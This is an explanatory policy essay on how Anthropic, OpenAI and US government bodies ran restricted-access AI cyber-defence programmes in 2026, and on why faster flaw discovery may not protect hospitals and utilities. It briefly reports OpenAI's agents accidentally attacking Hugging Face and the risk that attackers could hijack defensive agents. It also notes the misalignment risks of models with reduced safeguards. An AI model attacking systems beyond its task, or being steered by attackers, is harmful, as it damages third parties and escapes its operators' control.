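Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers did not know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.

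Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to check their own code and open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

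In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. A week later the company announced Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Fable 5 blocks some risky requests and passes them to an older model. Glasswing members could upgrade to Mythos 5, which is less restricted.

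In August, Anthropic began letting business customers have Mythos 5 scan code they own without giving them direct access to the model, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, which a person must approve, but they cannot tell Mythos 5 to write an attack. Security companies are building the model into their products in a similar way. Since 6 October, security professionals have also been able to apply for one of three levels of direct access.

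### OpenAI's tiers and credits

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models with fewer blocks on security work. Daybreak Red adds models trained for tasks such as turning a flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists the terms, which include identity checks, monitoring, limits on use and legal declarations. Since September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key.

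The tiers differ greatly in which requests the models will carry out. OpenAI tested the models on advanced requests, such as getting around a login check. One request was for a plainly dual-use tool that would bypass a Mac's password prompts and decrypt its browser's saved cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5 per cent of the advanced requests for ordinary users and 2 per cent for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red users can get, completed 95 per cent.

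Most defenders may not need the Red tier. On another OpenAI test, which rewards finding flaws and reporting them well, the specialised model did worse than the general one.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because of the hacking abilities it showed in safety tests. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, and Axios reported that the company would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

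On the same day, OpenAI committed $1 billion to help water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments, community banks and others with little money for security. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) says the company wants defenders to use the full amount within six months. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that OpenAI is giving credits, access and training, not cash. The credits presumably cost OpenAI less than their list price, and a utility that builds its routines around them may become a paying customer when they run out. The offer still has value, but the $1 billion figure overstates how much OpenAI is giving away.

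### What defenders repaired

By late May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Anthropic model in an earlier version. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total.

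The figures for open-source software are more complete. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and had experts, mostly from outside firms, check 1,752 of the flaws the model rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real, but agreed with the model's severity rating for only 1,094. The table shows how many reported flaws led to repairs, using counts from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

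| Flaws in open-source software | Reported or identified | Repaired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all severities, to 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Anthropic, high or critical only, to 22 May | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| OpenAI, 65 projects, autumn 2026 | 1,885 | 458 | 24% |

The comparison is rough because many of Anthropic's reports were only weeks old, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* counts issues not yet validated and patches that maintainers have accepted, whether or not users have installed them. The two companies also worked differently. OpenAI paired its models with experts from Trail of Bits, who helped develop and test 661 patches, of which maintainers accepted 69 per cent. Anthropic had reported 1,129 flaws to maintainers without checking them first, at the maintainers' request.

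Even so, Anthropic's reports overwhelmed some volunteer maintainers. Several told the company they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code did not have to wait for a volunteer to review each change, and they moved much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

Schneier (2026), a well-known security expert, complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust its figures. He also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Anthropic defends its secrecy by saying that publishing a flaw before users have installed the fix would help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold technical details, but each partner could still publish how many flaws it has found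 and how many it has fixed.

The evidence on whether Mythos was better than other companies' models is mixed. The AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks. Mozilla's experience is weaker evidence because Mozilla compared two Anthropic models on different versions of Firefox and did not test another company's model.

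### What governments contributed

The AI Security Institute's tests provided some independent evidence about Anthropic's model. In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June. It directed officials to design a voluntary scheme under which a developer can give the government a powerful model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The developer and the government can choose those partners together. According to Linklaters, another law firm, the National Security Agency was to design a classified test to decide which models the scheme covers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stresses that the order does not require developers to get a licence.

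The order also created a clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle, through which the government and companies share information about AI cyber threats. It required agencies to expand access to defensive AI tools for state and local authorities, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026). It only called for the White House budget office to assess whether existing grant programmes could fund AI that detects flaws.

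Ten days after signing the order, the administration told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two of the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 at the end of June, after two weeks of work with officials. Although Anthropic's other models remained available, a hospital deciding whether to reorganise its security around a new model could reasonably worry that the government might suspend access again.

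Governments have paid for little of the early access. The US government's purchasing agency, GSA, did negotiate a 50 per cent discount on OpenAI's models for federal, state, local and tribal bodies, with no minimum order. OpenAI also agreed to approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue at half price.

On 27 August more than 100 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Visa, published a letter calling for a surge in AI-powered cyber defence (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). They asked governments to coordinate across borders, fund protection for essential services that lack staff or money, and impose consequences on attackers. They also asked AI companies to provide access, funding and training, and to ensure people can trace what autonomous systems do. Several signatories, such as CrowdStrike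 and Palo Alto Networks, sell the products that new public funding would buy. They may be right about the danger, but a government should get independent advice on what a utility needs.

A bill from Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, would bring companies and officials together more formally. Johnson (2026), in *bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported on 22 October that their AI Cyber Defense Act would set up a roundtable at NIST to write voluntary standards for using AI to defend critical infrastructure. Harrigan wants organisations to have a ready-made set of best practices to choose from. This would help a utility that has no expert to compare products, though the utility would still need the money to buy them.

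### The Army's Project Griffin

The US Army is buying defensive AI from commercial suppliers through a pilot called Project Griffin. It wants AI agents that read data from the sensors on its networks and respond to intruders faster than human analysts can. The Army asked for proposals in August, received more than 100 and chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology. The pilot is worth $2.6 million in total, according to *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026).

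*Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) describes several Army requirements that are unusually specific about what could go wrong. The system must distinguish real threats from false alarms and record everything it does. Administrators must be able to set how confident it has to be before it acts, stop pending actions within seconds, and reverse commands it has already given. Officials also told suppliers that a cheap pilot followed by large token bills would be a problem.

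They also worried that attackers might take over the agents. An agent that can disconnect a computer to contain an intruder could also be tricked into disconnecting a healthy one. One official called it a reality check when OpenAI's agents accidentally attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The UK's challenge on AI agents addresses a similar danger.

Project Griffin is too new to have shown that it stops attacks. Other public bodies could still easily copy its requirements, but they would have more trouble finding specialists like the Army's, who can decide how confident an agent should be before it shuts something down.

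### Why access may not protect a hospital

A model can help a hospital find a dangerous flaw in its scanner, but the hospital usually cannot rewrite the scanner's software. It has to wait for the manufacturer to write a patch and check that the machine still works safely. If the patch changes how the machine treats or diagnoses patients, a regulator may have to approve it. The hospital then has to find a time to take the scanner out of use and install the patch.

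Suppose finding the flaw takes 30 days, writing the patch 14, testing and certifying it 60, and installing it 90. The hospital is exposed for 194 days. If a powerful model cuts the first step to one day, the total falls to 165 days, only 15 per cent less. If the hospital also cuts installation to ten days, the total is 85. The two weeks for a patch match Anthropic's average for serious flaws in open-source code, but the other step times are invented. The example shows why faster discovery does little for an organisation whose main delays come later.

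Some old equipment will never get a patch because its manufacturer has closed or stopped supporting it. A hospital can disconnect such a machine from the internet or restrict which computers can reach it. Anthropic's advice to network defenders includes similar measures, such as safer default settings, a second login check and detailed logs, which protect networks even when a patch arrives late. These measures require staff but not access to an advanced model.

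Staff are often the scarcest resource. A water utility's only computer technician may spend most of the week on billing software and broken laptops. If a model finds 200 possible flaws, somebody has to decide which ones matter, and a wrong repair to a control system could interrupt the water supply.

### Subsidies, tax relief and shared services

Subsidised access is the quickest remedy, because a company can issue credits within days. It works best for utilities that have capable staff and lack only the money for a good tool. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with access and technical help. OpenAI says teams used the support to find and confirm fixes while the water kept running. The technical help was probably essential for the smallest utilities, so a government subsidy should let defenders spend some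 of the money on people. It should also let them choose their supplier, because credits from one company tie them to its products.

Tax relief suits private companies better than public bodies or non-profits. With a 30 per cent tax credit, a community bank that spent $100,000 on security would pay $70,000 after the credit. Many water utilities and hospitals are public bodies or non-profits that pay little or no income tax, so an ordinary tax credit would give them little or nothing. A government could pay them the value of the credit in cash, but a grant would be simpler. The relief would also go to banks that were going to spend the money anyway.

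Shared services address the lack of staff. If a security engineer costs $150,000 a year, few small utilities can hire one. Thirty utilities could share a team of four for $20,000 each a year, and the team would learn from every repair. OpenAI is testing something similar with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps thousands of American public bodies respond to cyberattacks. The pilot gives a first group of public-sector and water system defenders access to Daybreak, training and hands-on help.

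An attacker who broke into a shared team's systems might reach all 30 utilities, and during a widespread attack they would all want help at once. A shared team is still the best of these options for most small organisations, because they would usually have no security team otherwise. A government could pay for the team and let it buy whichever models it found most useful, which would also give AI companies a reason to compete on price.

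### Keeping the model from attackers

Every new user gives attackers another way to get access. They might steal a defender's login, bribe an employee or apply under a false name. Johnson describes campaigns in which foreign companies allegedly used hundreds of false or resold accounts to ask American models questions, in some cases millions of them. The companies could then train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. The US government and AI developers have accused Chinese companies, among others.

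Hardware keys and identity checks make stolen or fake accounts less useful. Users who receive only a finished product, such as a patch, have less to copy and much less control over the model. Anthropic's scanning service therefore looks safer than direct access for most organisations. However, experts who test defences by attacking them still need direct access, and a list of unrepaired flaws is dangerous if stolen, no matter how the defender obtained it.

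The model can also cause harm without being stolen. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misalignment as well as misuse, and advises users to keep them isolated from the open internet and sensitive systems. Small organisations may find that advice hard to follow.

### Who counts as a defender

Project Glasswing's first partners included some of the richest companies in the world. There is a good argument for including companies whose software is widely used, since repairing a flaw in Windows or Chrome protects even people who have never heard of the project. The argument is weaker for the security firms among the partners, which could improve their products with a model that smaller competitors could not get. The security firms' customers would also have to pay for the benefit.

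*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. It added that restricting access lets AI companies keep dangerous abilities from criminals while still earning money from those abilities. A company might therefore favour a large future customer over a volunteer who maintains an important software library. Both companies have since admitted many more defenders, and OpenAI says it has approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, but applicants still depend on a private company's decision.

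Leaving the decision to governments would create other problems. Officials know more about which power stations and hospitals are essential, but the June suspension excluded people because of their nationality, regardless of their work. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run large projects of this kind. Such a body could publish its criteria, reserve places for small organisations and hear appeals. Until then, governments could at least ask developers to publish how many applicants they reject and why.

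### How long the head start lasts

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. If a developer publishes such a model openly, attackers can keep a copy that nobody can withdraw. Harrigan also puts the American lead over other countries at six to 12 months.

Supporters of restricted access reply that even a few months of early repairs are useful. That is true only if the new model is clearly better than what attackers already have. If Schneier is right that other models find flaws just as well, Anthropic's restrictions gave its partners less of an advantage than the company claimed, while keeping a useful tool from thousands of other defenders.

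Even on Anthropic's estimate, the smallest organisations have little time. Glasswing's launch partners received Mythos Preview in April, eight to 14 months before Anthropic expected competing models to be widespread. A water utility that received OpenAI credits in September had three to nine months. In the hospital example, removing a single flaw took more than five months (165 days), even with a model that found it in a day. A utility with similar delays might finish its first repairs only after attackers had a comparable model.
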